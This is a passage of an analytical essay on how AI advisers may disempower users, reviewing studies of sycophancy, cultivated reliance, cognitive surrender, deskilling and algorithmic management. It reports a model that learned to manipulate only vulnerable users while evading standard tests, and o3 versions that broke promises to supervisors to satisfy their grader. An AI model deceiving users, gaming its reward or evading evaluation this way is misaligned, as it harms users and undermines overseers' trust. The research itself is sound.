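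In another version, only 2% of the users rewarded harmful encouragement, and they were described as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to recognise these users and gave harmful encouragement only to them, while behaving properly with everyone else. A developer who tested it on typical users could easily have missed the problem. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often failed to detect it, and filtering the training data sometimes led the model to manipulate users more subtly.

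Most of this was manipulation for an immediate reward, and no conversation lasted more than two rounds, too few for reliance to build up. In one test, though, the reward came later. Simulated users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, then acted and rated the rest of the conversation. Those who tried it had a good experience and gave higher ratings. To earn these higher ratings, the model learned to influence what users did by playing down the risks. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this set-up was unrealistic.

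Current training seems to give models little reason to plan over months. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) reports that existing reinforcement learning for language models, in which a model learns from scores on its outputs, considers only people's immediate preferences. *Position* (2026), which argues for optimising language models for users' well-being, likewise describes training signals that favour whatever pleases the user in the next reply. In Oberman's terms, γ is close to zero, so an adviser will not give up immediate approval to build reliance.

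But building reliance may not reduce approval. Oberman assumes that a cultivating message pleases the user slightly less than the best plain answer. People often like being agreed with, and if flattery both earns higher ratings and builds reliance, c is zero or negative. Even an adviser that ignores the future will then cultivate, and fifteen-round sessions will not stop it. Some evidence suggests that the two effects go together. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) found that people who saw AI as warmer turned to it more for answers to subjective personal questions, although using it more might also make people see it as warmer.

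*Position* points out that usage-based pricing and retention goals reward companies for keeping users engaged. A company that tests two versions of an assistant and keeps the one that more people still use a month later is selecting for long-term reliance, even if it trained both versions on single replies. That version might also be the more useful one, and the company could not tell from retention figures alone. This kind of selection seems a more likely route to reliance than deliberate cultivation by today's chatbots. If so, how far ahead the developer looks matters more than how far ahead the model does.

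Future models could pursue approval more deliberately. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied whether reinforcement learning teaches models to serve the grader, meaning whatever scores them, rather than the people they work for. The two are normally hard to distinguish because a grader usually rewards what users and developers want. The researchers therefore changed what a model believed each party wanted and observed whose wishes it followed.

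Researchers took saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities-focused training run without safety training. They trained one copy of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as articles and memos, in which the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. They trained another copy on documents that reversed the two preferences. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task.

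| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The grader's supposed wishes shifted the models' behaviour by 16 percentage points early in training and 78 points late in training. The models also sided increasingly with the grader on coding style choices where neither option was better, such as single or double quotation marks. When the documents set users against the company's leadership instead, the models' behaviour changed comparatively little during training. So training seems to have made them more responsive to the grader in particular, rather than to instructions in general.

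These results concern coding and related tasks, and the versions tested had not had the safety training that a released model gets. A program that checks code also doesn't reward a model for making users dependent. Højmark and colleagues therefore provide evidence that training can make a model pursue its reward at the expense of the people it serves, but not that any model has tried to make those people reliant. For a model to try that, its grader would have to give higher scores when users rely on it more, and the model would have to expect to benefit from those scores later.

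Developers could create these conditions while trying to protect users. *Long-term Measurements* recommends training on data that cover longer periods, so that a model loses reward when its users' preferences or skills deteriorate. This could work if the data measure such harm. But if developers mainly ask people after six months how satisfied they are with their assistant, they will be rewarding approval over a long relationship. In Oberman's model, those are the conditions under which an adviser benefits from building reliance.

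## What records of ordinary use show

Experiments and models show what an adviser could do to its users, but not how often it happens. Sharma, McCain, Douglas and Duvenaud looked for signs of it in a random sample of 1,499,397 conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chat service. To protect privacy, Claude models read and rated the conversations, and the researchers saw only counts and summaries of similar conversations.

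### Disempowerment and its potential

Sharma and colleagues count people as disempowered when they hold false beliefs, make value judgements that are not their own or act against their values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince her that the forest is only scrubland, or pressure her into putting economic needs above wildlife when she doesn't really rank them that way. Or she might know the facts and care about the forest, but be short of time and submit a comment the assistant wrote, which fails to express her view. By this definition she is disempowered in that last case, although she was still able to write her own comment.

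A transcript rarely shows what someone's values are, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment, meaning whether a conversation was the kind that could lead to it. They compare this to visiting a doctor, who controls the prescriptions and much of what the patient understands about the illness. That creates potential for disempowerment even if the doctor always does what the patient would want.

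The study rated each kind of potential as none, mild, moderate or severe. An assistant that lets a wrong statistic pass creates mild potential for false beliefs, and one that confirms a delusion creates severe potential. For actions, a user who asks "should I send this now?" is rated mild, and one who hands over decisions in many areas of life is rated severe.

### Checking the ratings

A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded conversations in which the user had malicious aims and those that had little to do with disempowerment, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the 110,233 conversations that remained, about 7% of the total.

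To test the stronger model, a person rated 50 conversations on seven scales. The model's rating matched the person's 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. In a test on another 5,000 conversations, the screen wrongly discarded about 12% of those with moderate or severe ratings.

These checks are a weak test of how accurate the rarest ratings are. If the stronger model wrongly gave a severe rating for false beliefs to one in 150 of the conversations that passed the screen, those mistakes would account for nearly two-thirds of the severe cases it found, and a test on 50 conversations could easily miss the problem. The screen's mistakes, by contrast, make the rates too low. Sharma and colleagues say their rates are not precise estimates.

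### How often it happened

The table combines the study's rates with the more detailed figures in Anthropic's summary of it.

| | Mild potential | Moderate potential | Severe potential | Signs of actual harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 (0.076%) | 1 in 2,100 (0.048%) |
| Value judgements not one's own | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Actions against one's values | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 (0.018%) |

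The rates depended heavily on the topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one kind, as did about 5% of those about health. The rate was under 1% for software development, which came up in about 40% of all conversations.

Signs of actual harm included users acting on a false belief or regretting a message the assistant had written for them. The true rates could be higher, because people who regret following advice may never go back and say so. The researchers found no cases of users adopting values that weren't their own, which is not surprising, because people who have absorbed someone else's values may not notice and so wouldn't complain.

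Even low rates can add up to many conversations. Sharma and colleagues imagine a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day. At a rate of 0.076%, about 76,000 of them would have severe potential to give the user false beliefs. About 48,000 a day would show signs that a user had adopted a false belief, and 18,000 would show signs of actions against the user's values. These totals hold only if the chatbot and its users resemble Claude and its users, which they may not.

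The number of people affected is harder to estimate. If conversations with severe potential for false beliefs occurred at random, someone with 1,000 conversations a year would have about a 53% chance of at least one. But Anthropic says these patterns mostly involve people who repeatedly seek guidance on personal and emotional decisions, so a few users may have many such conversations and most may have none.

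### Scripts and masters

The false beliefs usually began as users' own suspicions, which the assistant then agreed with, sometimes in words like "CONFIRMED" or "100% certain". Some users came to see everyday events as proof that relatives or intelligence agencies were stalking them. But the most common subject was what another person thought or felt, such as whether an ambiguous text message meant love. In these cases the ratings measured unjustified confidence rather than error, since an assistant that declares a husband abusive after hearing only his wife's side may be right.

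For actions, the assistant most often wrote complete scripts for users. In one group of conversations, users asked what to say before nearly every message to someone they were attracted to. The assistant gave them the wording, the emojis and the timing, such as waiting three or four hours before replying. Users sent the messages with few or no changes and came back for the next one. They had chosen whom to pursue, but the assistant made almost all the decisions about how to do it. Some users who sent such messages to partners or relatives immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

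A few users treated the assistant as a superior. They called it "Master", described themselves as its servant or property, and asked permission to eat or sleep. About one conversation in 3,900 received a severe rating for treating the assistant as an authority. Some of these were role-play, and a user who sets up a role-play is still giving the instructions, at least at first. The classifier also mistakenly flagged conversations in which the user made the assistant play the servant. Most users who did put the assistant above themselves cast it as an expert or mentor.

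Anthropic stresses in its summary that users ask for all this, and that Claude goes along with them rather than pushing them. The transcripts support that description, but a single conversation cannot show how the user came to ask. In Oberman's model of growing reliance, an adviser's earlier messages make the user more willing to follow later ones. Someone who asks for a script in December may have learned to ask from replies they got in June.

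### More of it, and good ratings

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

People rated more conversations about risky topics as the year went on, but this cannot fully explain the rise, because the rates also rose within those topics. The rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but it took months, and Anthropic reports that sycophancy has been falling with each new generation of models.

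The increase might also reflect a change in who rates conversations or which ones they rate. As models make fewer simple mistakes, fewer people have reason to complain about such mistakes, so troubled personal conversations could become a larger share of rated conversations without becoming more common overall.

People may also confide more as they get used to the assistant, though some evidence points the other way. Carrigan (2026), in *Regular Claude users are slightly less likely to have personal conversations*, quotes an Anthropic paper that found that people who had used Claude for at least six months had 10% fewer personal conversations. Carrigan had expected people who used a chatbot for practical tasks to gradually start telling it about their lives. But the paper compared different people, and those who signed up early may always have been more interested in work than in talking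 about themselves.

Across topics, users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential. They may have liked being agreed with or told what to do, or the conversations may have helped them in other ways. Each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious reply.

Users who seemed to have acted against their values gave ratings well below average, partly because the researchers often identified these cases by the user's regret. But users who had adopted a false belief gave above-average ratings, which suggests that many of them never noticed anything wrong.

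Training could reward replies that win this kind of approval, so Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which scores replies during training according to what people are likely to prefer. They had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 artificial conversations, kept the 360 most likely to draw disempowering replies, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each of those 32 times. Picking the replies that the preference model scored highest did not much change how common disempowering replies were. Training with this preference model would therefore probably not make the problem much worse, but would do little to fix it.

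### What one company's transcripts leave out

The study treats each conversation separately, so a user who asks for one small decision in each of 20 conversations may look independent in all of them. The researchers expect rates to differ between companies because their models and users differ. They published their rating instructions so that others could repeat the study elsewhere.

The study does not compare Claude's advice with human advice. Friends also declare people's partners toxic and help them write messages to an ex, usually after hearing only one side. Nobody knows whether an 8% rate for relationship conversations is higher or lower than the rate among friends. If it is lower, people who turn from their friends to Claude might be better off, even though some conversations go badly.

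Two of the four authors, Sharma and McCain, worked at Anthropic, which made both the assistant and the models that rated it. A company has an interest in finding that its product rarely does harm. But the rising trend and the high ratings for risky conversations are unflattering findings, and Sharma and colleagues presented the study at ICML, a major machine-learning conference. A more serious problem is that outsiders cannot check the ratings against the conversations.

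Anthropic has since run a pilot in which groups from Stanford, Oxford and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, studied its data (Anthropic, 2026). The groups chose their own questions and were free to publish inconvenient answers, but they too saw only totals. They tested their questions on a public collection of chats, but some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude's data.

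### What people ask for and hand over

People ask Claude for personal guidance in about 6% of conversations, according to Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026). The company took a million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept one per user. In about 38,000 of those left, people asked what they should do in their own lives. Health made up 27% of these, careers 26%, relationships 12% and personal finance 11%.

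Claude was sycophantic in 9% of the guidance conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. It was sycophantic twice as often when users pushed back (18%) as when they did not (9%). Sharma and colleagues generally treated pushback as a sign that users were thinking for themselves. But if an assistant gives in too easily when users push back, they lose some of the benefit of a second opinion.

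Anthropic then trained newer models on artificial conversations about relationships. In a difficult test on this topic, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6, although other changes between the models may have contributed. The rates from December 2025 may therefore be out of date.

Only 22% of people seeking guidance mentioned having looked for help elsewhere, such as from family or a professional, though others may have done so without saying it. Some said they were using AI because they could not get or afford a professional, so without Claude they may have had no advice. Anthropic notes that it cannot tell from transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind, or whom people would otherwise have asked.

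The Stanford group studied how much of a task people hand over. In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) analysed 249,834 Claude.ai conversations from April and May 2026. About a third contained no task. Of the rest, 56% involved work that affected other people, was hard to undo or had a large impact in some other way. That is about 37% of all conversations, although Anthropic wrote in its account of the pilot that over half of conversations involved such work.

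In 72% of conversations, the person led and the AI assisted. The AI did the work with little or no human input in 18%, most often on jobs like making slides or converting documents. People were also more careful when more was at stake. They used the AI's output unchanged in 21% of the most trivial tasks but only 13% of the most serious ones, and serious tasks took nearly twice as many turns.

Shao and colleagues conclude that people mostly direct the AI rather than passively defer to it. But they also found that people tend to state vague goals and often ask for the whole result at once. Someone who asks for "a fair contract with my tenant" and then rewrites half the draft has directed the AI, but the AI may still have decided which clauses the contract needed. The ratings are also rather uncertain. For each question, the researchers revised their instructions until the rating model's answers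 matched their own on ten sample conversations, so that match is not an independent test of the ratings.

Agents take on more of the work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or the agent. On average, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. The agent took about ten actions for each instruction.

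People who knew more about the subject handed over more work at a time. A novice's instruction led to about five actions, and an expert's to about twelve. The model identified experts partly by how precisely they gave directions and whether they corrected the agent, so people can hand over more work without losing control of it. Counting decisions also has a weakness, because many are joint. If the agent proposes a method and the user says "fine", attributing the choice to only one of them leaves out the other's part in it.

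### Why the trials found so much more

In the coin-flip trial, the agent's leaning determined most of the analysts' choices, whereas Sharma and colleagues found severe potential for any one kind of disempowerment in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. These results are compatible because the two studies looked for different things. An analyst who lets the agent choose between two defensible measures of productivity has not acquired a false belief or gone against any deeply held value. The rating instructions that Sharma and colleagues used treat code, data analysis and professional reports as having no potential for disempowerment through actions unless they involve value-laden matters such as ethics, politics or major life decisions. The screen would probably have discarded most such conversations before they were counted.

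The trial's researchers also assigned the agents' leanings at random, so they could compare analysts whose agents favoured different options. Records of ordinary use don't allow that comparison. If Claude recommended the same option to every analyst on Claude.ai, each transcript would show a sensible suggestion and a satisfied user, but not what the user would have chosen with a different adviser.

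The trials with hostile advisers measured how people respond when an adviser tries to mislead them. Claude.ai's assistant presumably isn't instructed to mislead people, so its users would seldom face that situation. A low rate of harm in ordinary use is therefore no evidence that people would resist a hostile adviser.

When a company replaces a model with one that leans differently, it could use its own records to compare what similar users choose before and after the change. If users ask for the same things but end up with different statistical methods or insurance plans, the model's leaning probably determines part of the outcome.

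## Losing the ability to check the system or do without it

Users can nearly always reject what an AI system tells them, but this helps little if they cannot tell good answers from bad ones. Ruth did worse when she overruled a better system at random than when she always followed it. To benefit from overruling a system, users must look for its mistakes, be able to recognise them, and have another way to get the task done.

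### Accepting wrong answers

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested how often people accept a chatbot's wrong answers to puzzles they could have solved themselves. They used seven short puzzles of the kind where a wrong answer comes to mind first. In a well-known example of this kind, five machines make five widgets in five minutes, and the question is how long 100 machines need to make 100 widgets. Many people say 100 minutes, but the answer is five. Some participants worked alone, while others could consult a chatbot. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and to argue confidently for the tempting wrong answer to the rest.

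In the first experiment, with 359 people, those with access to the chatbot opened it for just over half of the puzzles. When they opened it and it was wrong, they adopted its answer 80% of the time. People working alone got 46% of the puzzles right, while those with access to the chatbot got 71% right when its answer was correct and about 32% right when it was wrong. Those with access were also more confident than people working alone, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

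Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which means adopting a system's answer with little scrutiny instead of working one out. The 80% figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have given the same wrong answer without it. If those who opened the chatbot would otherwise have done as well as people working alone, about 54 in 100 of their answers would have been wrong anyway. The overall scores imply that bad advice raised this to about 81, so it added roughly 27 wrong answers in every 100.

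In another of the experiments, some participants earned money for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected wrong advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% for people without pay or feedback. Pay and feedback raised accuracy by about as much on a puzzle without the chatbot, from 42% to 64%. The incentives therefore seem to have made people think harder in general, but most still accepted the wrong answer.

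Participants had some reason to trust the chatbot, because chatbots are usually reliable on easy puzzles. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a more reliable system can be the best policy. But participants who got feedback could see that this chatbot was often wrong, and a little arithmetic would have exposed each mistake. The experiments did not compare the chatbot with a human adviser.

People may also become less aware that they need help. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports this effect even when the advice is wrong and people have an incentive to be accurate. Someone who adopts a wrong answer instead of admitting they don't know has no reason to ask somebody else.

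### Finishing more and understanding less

Professional work is harder to check than a puzzle. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) asked 20 data scientists, designers, product managers and software engineers at a large technology company to think aloud while they worked with a coding agent for half an hour. Each had to build a prototype that predicts which employees will leave a company. The dataset did not record who had left, as the instructions pointed out.

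When left to itself, the agent filled this gap in a circular way. For instance, it might label everyone with long hours and few meetings as having left, and then "predict" departures from hours and meetings. Such a model can score above 90% accuracy, but only by reproducing the rule the agent used to make the labels. Of the 15 participants who built a model, 11 submitted one with this flaw without noticing it, including four experts in data science. Only two participants noticed the problem or deliberately avoided it, and both were data scientists.

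The researchers chose this task knowing that the agent would get it wrong by default, so 11 out of 15 is not a typical failure rate. In the coin-flip trial, analysts who used an agent made far fewer serious mistakes than those without one. The think-aloud study is more useful as evidence of what people do when an agent fails.

Participants who delegated more to the agent completed more of the task (a correlation of 0.59) but understood less of the result (−0.73). One designer sent only two prompts, produced everything the task required, and afterwards could not explain how the model worked. The evidence is weak for Ma and colleagues' claim that people who delegated more were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Those who handed the implementation to the agent averaged 52% for validity, against 62% for those who steered it themselves, and with so few participants that difference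 could be chance.

The study cannot show that delegating caused the poor understanding, because participants chose how much to delegate, and those who knew more statistics tended to stay more involved. The time limit also made it hard to both finish and understand the work, since the company had given job applicants several days for the same task. But knowing the subject was not enough to ensure understanding, as three of the eight experts scored zero for it. One of them had given the work to three sub-agents and ran out of time before reading the result.

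Some participants tried to check the work but did not know what to look for. One designer said she "cannot really pick out issues, but I will keep reading". Two others had the agents do the checking, and both ended up with a complete notebook that still contained the flaw. Participants were also poor judges of their own involvement. Seven of the 12 novices took less part in the work than they had said they usually would.

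People also miss such mistakes in work done without AI. In a separate exercise, participants reviewed a flawed analysis without an agent. Most found the mistakes that were plain from the text, such as leaving out everyone who did not use a certain tool. But nobody objected to an explanation of what a negative correlation would mean, although the correlation was −0.005, which is practically zero. An agent makes this weakness more serious because it can produce work much faster than anyone can check the claims against the evidence.

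### When checking stops paying

Users may have good reason to check less as a system improves. Let p be the chance that an answer is wrong, d the share of mistakes that a check would catch, and L the loss from a mistake that nobody catches. A check that costs c is worthwhile if

pdL > c.

Suppose a check takes ten minutes and catches 80% of mistakes, and each uncaught mistake wastes ten hours. If 10% of answers are wrong, a check saves 0.1 × 0.8 × 600 = 48 minutes on average, far more than the ten it takes. If only 1% are wrong, it saves less than five minutes. The user should stop checking when the error rate falls to about 2%.

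A user who stops checking the system's answers once it becomes more reliable is better off. If the system gets 10% of answers wrong and the user checks every one, 2% of answers contain a mistake that the user misses. If the system gets 1% wrong and the user checks none, 1% contain a mistake, and the user saves the time spent checking. Managers stop checking reliable employees' work for the same reason.

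But a user who has stopped checking can no longer tell what the error rate is. If an update raised it from 1% back to 10%, the user might not notice until something went badly wrong. The user may also get worse at checking. If they now catch only 40% of mistakes, checking is worthwhile only if the error rate exceeds about 4%. At an error rate of 3%, checking every answer would therefore be worthwhile for a practised user but not for one who is out of practice.

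This calculation also counts only mistakes, so someone who relies on it would have no reason to look for a lean.

### What happens to skills people stop using

The best evidence that AI can weaken people's abilities comes from students. In a field experiment that Bastani and colleagues published in 2025, some students practised maths with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot. They did better than a control group while they had the chatbot, but worse once they had to work without it (Heydari, 2026, *Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems*). After four 90-minute sessions, they scored 17% lower in unaided exams (Park, Kim and Han, 2026, *The enrichment paradox*). Other students used a tutoring version of the same model, which gave hints instead of answers and drew on guidance from teachers. This version prevented most or all of the loss.

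This design supports a causal reading because the control group shows how students would have done without the chatbot. Heydari points out that taking AI away from people and testing them reveals only what they can do now, not what they would have learned if they had never used it. The tutoring version also suggests that the harm came from getting ready-made answers rather than from using AI at all. But because these students were still learning the material, the experiment shows that AI can stop people from gaining a skill, not that it can make them lose one they already have.

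Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen, and used it on some days but not others. To find out whether the doctors had become worse on the days without the AI, the researchers measured how often the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

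In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors before, during and after their use of a similar system. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp at least 5 mm across.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure to it |
|---|---|---|---|
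| Polish, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norwegian, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norwegian, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The Polish doctors' unaided detection rate fell by 6 percentage points, or about a fifth. But this comparison has no control group, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists, carrying out nearly twice as many of the examinations studied as before. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been more rushed. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they had no record of how long doctors spent looking.

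The Polish detection rate was also lower with AI than before doctors started using it, which is odd because randomised trials find that such systems raise detection by about 8 points on average. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors in those trials had become worse at working without AI, which made the AI look more useful than it was. A change in patients or workload would be a simpler explanation for the low rates both with and without AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians and treats the Polish study as an early signal.

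The Norwegian doctors showed no significant loss after they stopped using the system, but a loss is still possible. The results for the experienced doctors are compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%. The inexperienced doctors had gained many months of practice by the last phase, and perhaps they would have improved more without AI.

Both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may be temporary. Doctors who often have AI may look less carefully on the days without it, a habit that should be easier to reverse than the loss of a skill. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopies when they had AI.

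A hospital could easily miss such a decline. Heydari gives an example in which performance with AI falls from 90 to 85 while unaided performance falls from 80 to 70. The benefit of AI appears to grow from 10 points to 15, although the hospital is doing worse than before. Similarly, anyone comparing only the Polish centres' days with and without AI would have credited AI with about 3 extra points and missed the decline.

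### Two equations for skill and delegation

None of these studies lasted long enough to show whether a small loss of skill leads to a larger one. That could happen if people who lose skill delegate more, and so practise even less. Park and colleagues built a model of this process. It tracks a person's skill H and the share of work they delegate D, both between 0 and 1. The AI's ability K is fixed. The two quantities change at these rates:

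rate of change of H = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

rate of change of D = γ(K − H)D(1 − D) + δD²(1 − D).

In the first equation, α is the speed of learning and β is the speed of forgetting. People learn from the work they still do (1 − D), and they learn faster if they already have some skill. The constant ε, set at 0.01, allows someone with no skill to start learning. In the second equation, people delegate more when the AI is better than they are, and γ is how strongly they respond to that gap. The last term, with strength δ, represents pressure from other people who delegate.

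For example, leaving ε aside, if α and β are both 0.1, someone with a skill of 0.6 who delegates a fifth of their work gains 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.0192 from practice and loses 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.012 by forgetting, so their skill grows. If they delegated half of their work, they would gain 0.012 and lose 0.03, so their skill would shrink. If the AI's ability is 0.8, they will delegate more over time, so their skill can grow at first and decline later.

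The model has two stable states, which people return to after a small disturbance. In one, they have full skill and delegate nothing. If they try the AI, they find it does worse than they do and go back to working alone. In the other, they have no skill and delegate everything. If they try to do some of the work themselves, they do it badly and return to the AI.

In the equations, the skilled state remains stable as long as K is below 1, which is when the AI is worse than a fully skilled person. The threshold near 0.85 comes from a simulation of 100 people whose behaviour varies at random. With K below 0.80, their average skill stays above 0.80. It drops to 0.59 at K = 0.85 and to 0.16 at K = 0.90. By chance, some people delegate so much that they slide towards dependence, and social pressure encourages others to follow. Under other assumptions, the threshold ranges from about 0.82 to 0.92.

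The simulation also gives a reason to worry about very reliable systems. At K = 0.9, people whose AI never fails end up with a skill of 0.13, while those whose AI is unavailable a quarter of the time end up with 0.35, because each failure makes them practise.

### How well the model fits the evidence

Park and colleagues estimated the speed of forgetting in education, medicine, navigation and aviation. For each field, they chose the β that reproduces a single figure, such as the students' 17% lower scores. A model with one adjustable number can always match one figure, so these matches are no evidence for the model. The figures are also doubtful. For medicine, they treated the whole Polish decline as lost skill. For navigation, they took a correlation between GPS use and memory from Dahmani and Bohbot's follow-up of only 13 drivers and turned it into a 30% loss. For aviation, they treated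 the failure of 38% of pilots on certain tasks as a 38% loss of skill.

The main test of the model used 102 average maths scores from 15 countries in PISA, an international exam for 15-year-olds, between 2003 and 2022. The model accounts for 95% of the variation in the scores with three adjustable numbers. But it uses internet adoption as a stand-in for delegation, and the data end before ChatGPT was released. Scores can also fall for many other reasons. Across the richer countries that belong to the OECD, the average fell by 28 points, 17 of them after 2018, a period that includes the pandemic's school closures. A good fit to these scores is very weak evidence of what AI does to adults' skills at work.

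The estimates of K come from tests that nearly every new model passes, and such tests cannot show how close AI is to a threshold. Park and colleagues divided AI models' scores on four tests of knowledge, coding, medicine and law by the scores of human experts. By this measure, GPT-4 passed the threshold in March 2023 with 0.86. The newest model they included, GPT-4.1 from April 2025, scored 0.96, and current models would be at or near the maximum of 1. The tests also leave out much of what professionals do, which is why the researchers call their estimates upper bounds.

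Park and colleagues say that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice to recover its skills. This estimate depends on a very low speed of learning, α. According to their first equation, people who stop delegating take about 4.6/α units of time to go from no skill to half of full skill. With α = 0.013, the value fitted to the school scores, that is about 350 years if the unit is a year. But children also start with no maths, and by the same equation they would take just as long, whereas in schools they reach that level in about ten years.

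The researchers say that current evidence supports their rates of skill loss but not the two stable states or the threshold. Testing those predictions would require long studies, for instance of whether people who have lost most of a skill recover it when they stop using AI.

### Small differences at the start

Huang and Vishnoi (2026) reached similar conclusions with a different model in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*. Their model also has a skilled state and a dependent one, but they worked out mathematically which starting points lead to each. They do not claim to have fitted the model to real people.

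Their model shows that delegation alone does not cause a collapse. If people always delegate the same share p of their work, their skill settles at

(1 − p)/(1 − p + Δp),

where Δ (delta) measures how fast unused skill decays compared with how fast practice builds it. With Δ = 2, someone who always delegates a fifth of their work keeps two-thirds of full skill. A collapse becomes possible only when people also adjust how much they delegate according to who did better.

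Where they end up then depends on how much they delegate at first. With Δ = 2 and the AI's ability at 0.5, the dividing line for people exactly as good as the AI is one third of the work. Someone who starts by delegating 30% ends up fully skilled, while someone who starts at 36% ends up fully dependent. When the AI's ability is 0.8, people who match it become dependent if they start by delegating more than 11%. Better AI therefore makes dependence more likely, but the dividing line moves gradually, with no sudden change at 0.85.

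Early results can be misleading. In one of Huang and Vishnoi's examples, a learner with a skill of 0.4 delegates 30% of the work to an AI with an ability of 0.5. At first the learner does better than they would have without AI, but in the end they do worse. A company that tried the AI for a month might see only the improvement.

The learner ends up worse only because of the model's assumption that, with enough practice, a person would surpass the AI. Park and colleagues' skilled state depends on the same assumption. Where AI does better than any person could, becoming dependent on it need not make the work worse. People can still lose control, because they would no longer know whether the system's bias had changed.

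Both models also assume that people delegate whatever the AI does better. But Go players kept playing after programs surpassed them. People practise skills they enjoy or take pride in, so the models probably apply better to work people would be glad to get rid of, such as filling in tax returns.

### Lost skills that cost no control

People have been giving up skills for centuries, often without regret. Few sailors can still navigate by the stars, and Sharma and colleagues explicitly exclude such losses from their definition of disempowerment. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), a study of students' work on maths problems, argues that calculators, spreadsheets and search engines saved a great deal of effort without the loss of knowledge it finds with generative AI. It attributes the difference to cognitive surrender. A student with a calculator hands over the arithmetic but still has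 to decide what to calculate, while a student with a chatbot can hand over the reasoning as well.

People can also use the time they save to learn something else. Park and colleagues tested this in a version of their model with two skills. People who spent all the time they saved on one skill practising the other ended up with slightly more skill in total, until AI could do both. The new skill might be supervision. One expert in the think-aloud study said that data scientists now work more like product managers and read summaries instead of code. It is less certain whether they can supervise well for long without writing code.

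People who lose a skill also lose control if they can no longer notice when the system's bias affects the result. A sailor who cannot navigate by the stars depends on satellites, but a ship has only one true position, which a lighthouse or a second receiver can confirm. A driver who can no longer read a map has no equally simple way to tell whether the navigation software favours some routes over others.

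People can judge some work they cannot do themselves, as when someone who cannot cook sends back a bad meal. In other work, losing the ability to do the task probably means losing much of the ability to check it. The creator of a circular model, for example, cannot tell from its impressive accuracy score that it is worthless. To see the problem, they have to understand how the agent built it, and people seem to learn that largely by building models themselves.

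Users also need their skills if they may want to take a task back from AI. The Polish doctors still decided what to remove, whether or not the AI had marked it. But if a hospital's doctors became much worse at working without AI, and no other supplier had a similar product, the hospital could hardly refuse a higher price or an unwelcome update.

Not everyone has to keep every skill. A client can pay a second accountant to check the books, but the client, like the farm cooperative's board, first has to realise there is something to ask about.

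## Systems that give people instructions

Some software gives workers instructions and determines what they earn by following them, so they can't ignore it as easily as they could an adviser. Researchers call the use of such software algorithmic management. A ride-hailing app tells drivers whom to pick up, where to go and what the trip will pay. Delivery apps do much the same for couriers, and similar software tells warehouse workers which item to fetch next and how fast to work.

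The app is run for the company, so the company, not the driver, is its user in the sense of the party it serves. The app can therefore direct the driver as a boss would while remaining the company's tool.

### What an app decides for a driver

Uber sets both the passenger's fare and the driver's pay. Until 2023, it kept a fixed share of each UK fare, at first 20% and later 25%, and the driver got the rest. In February 2023, it introduced "dynamic pricing" in London. This system sets the fare and the pay separately for each trip, based on the time, the place, the chance of a cancellation and other factors that Uber does not disclose.

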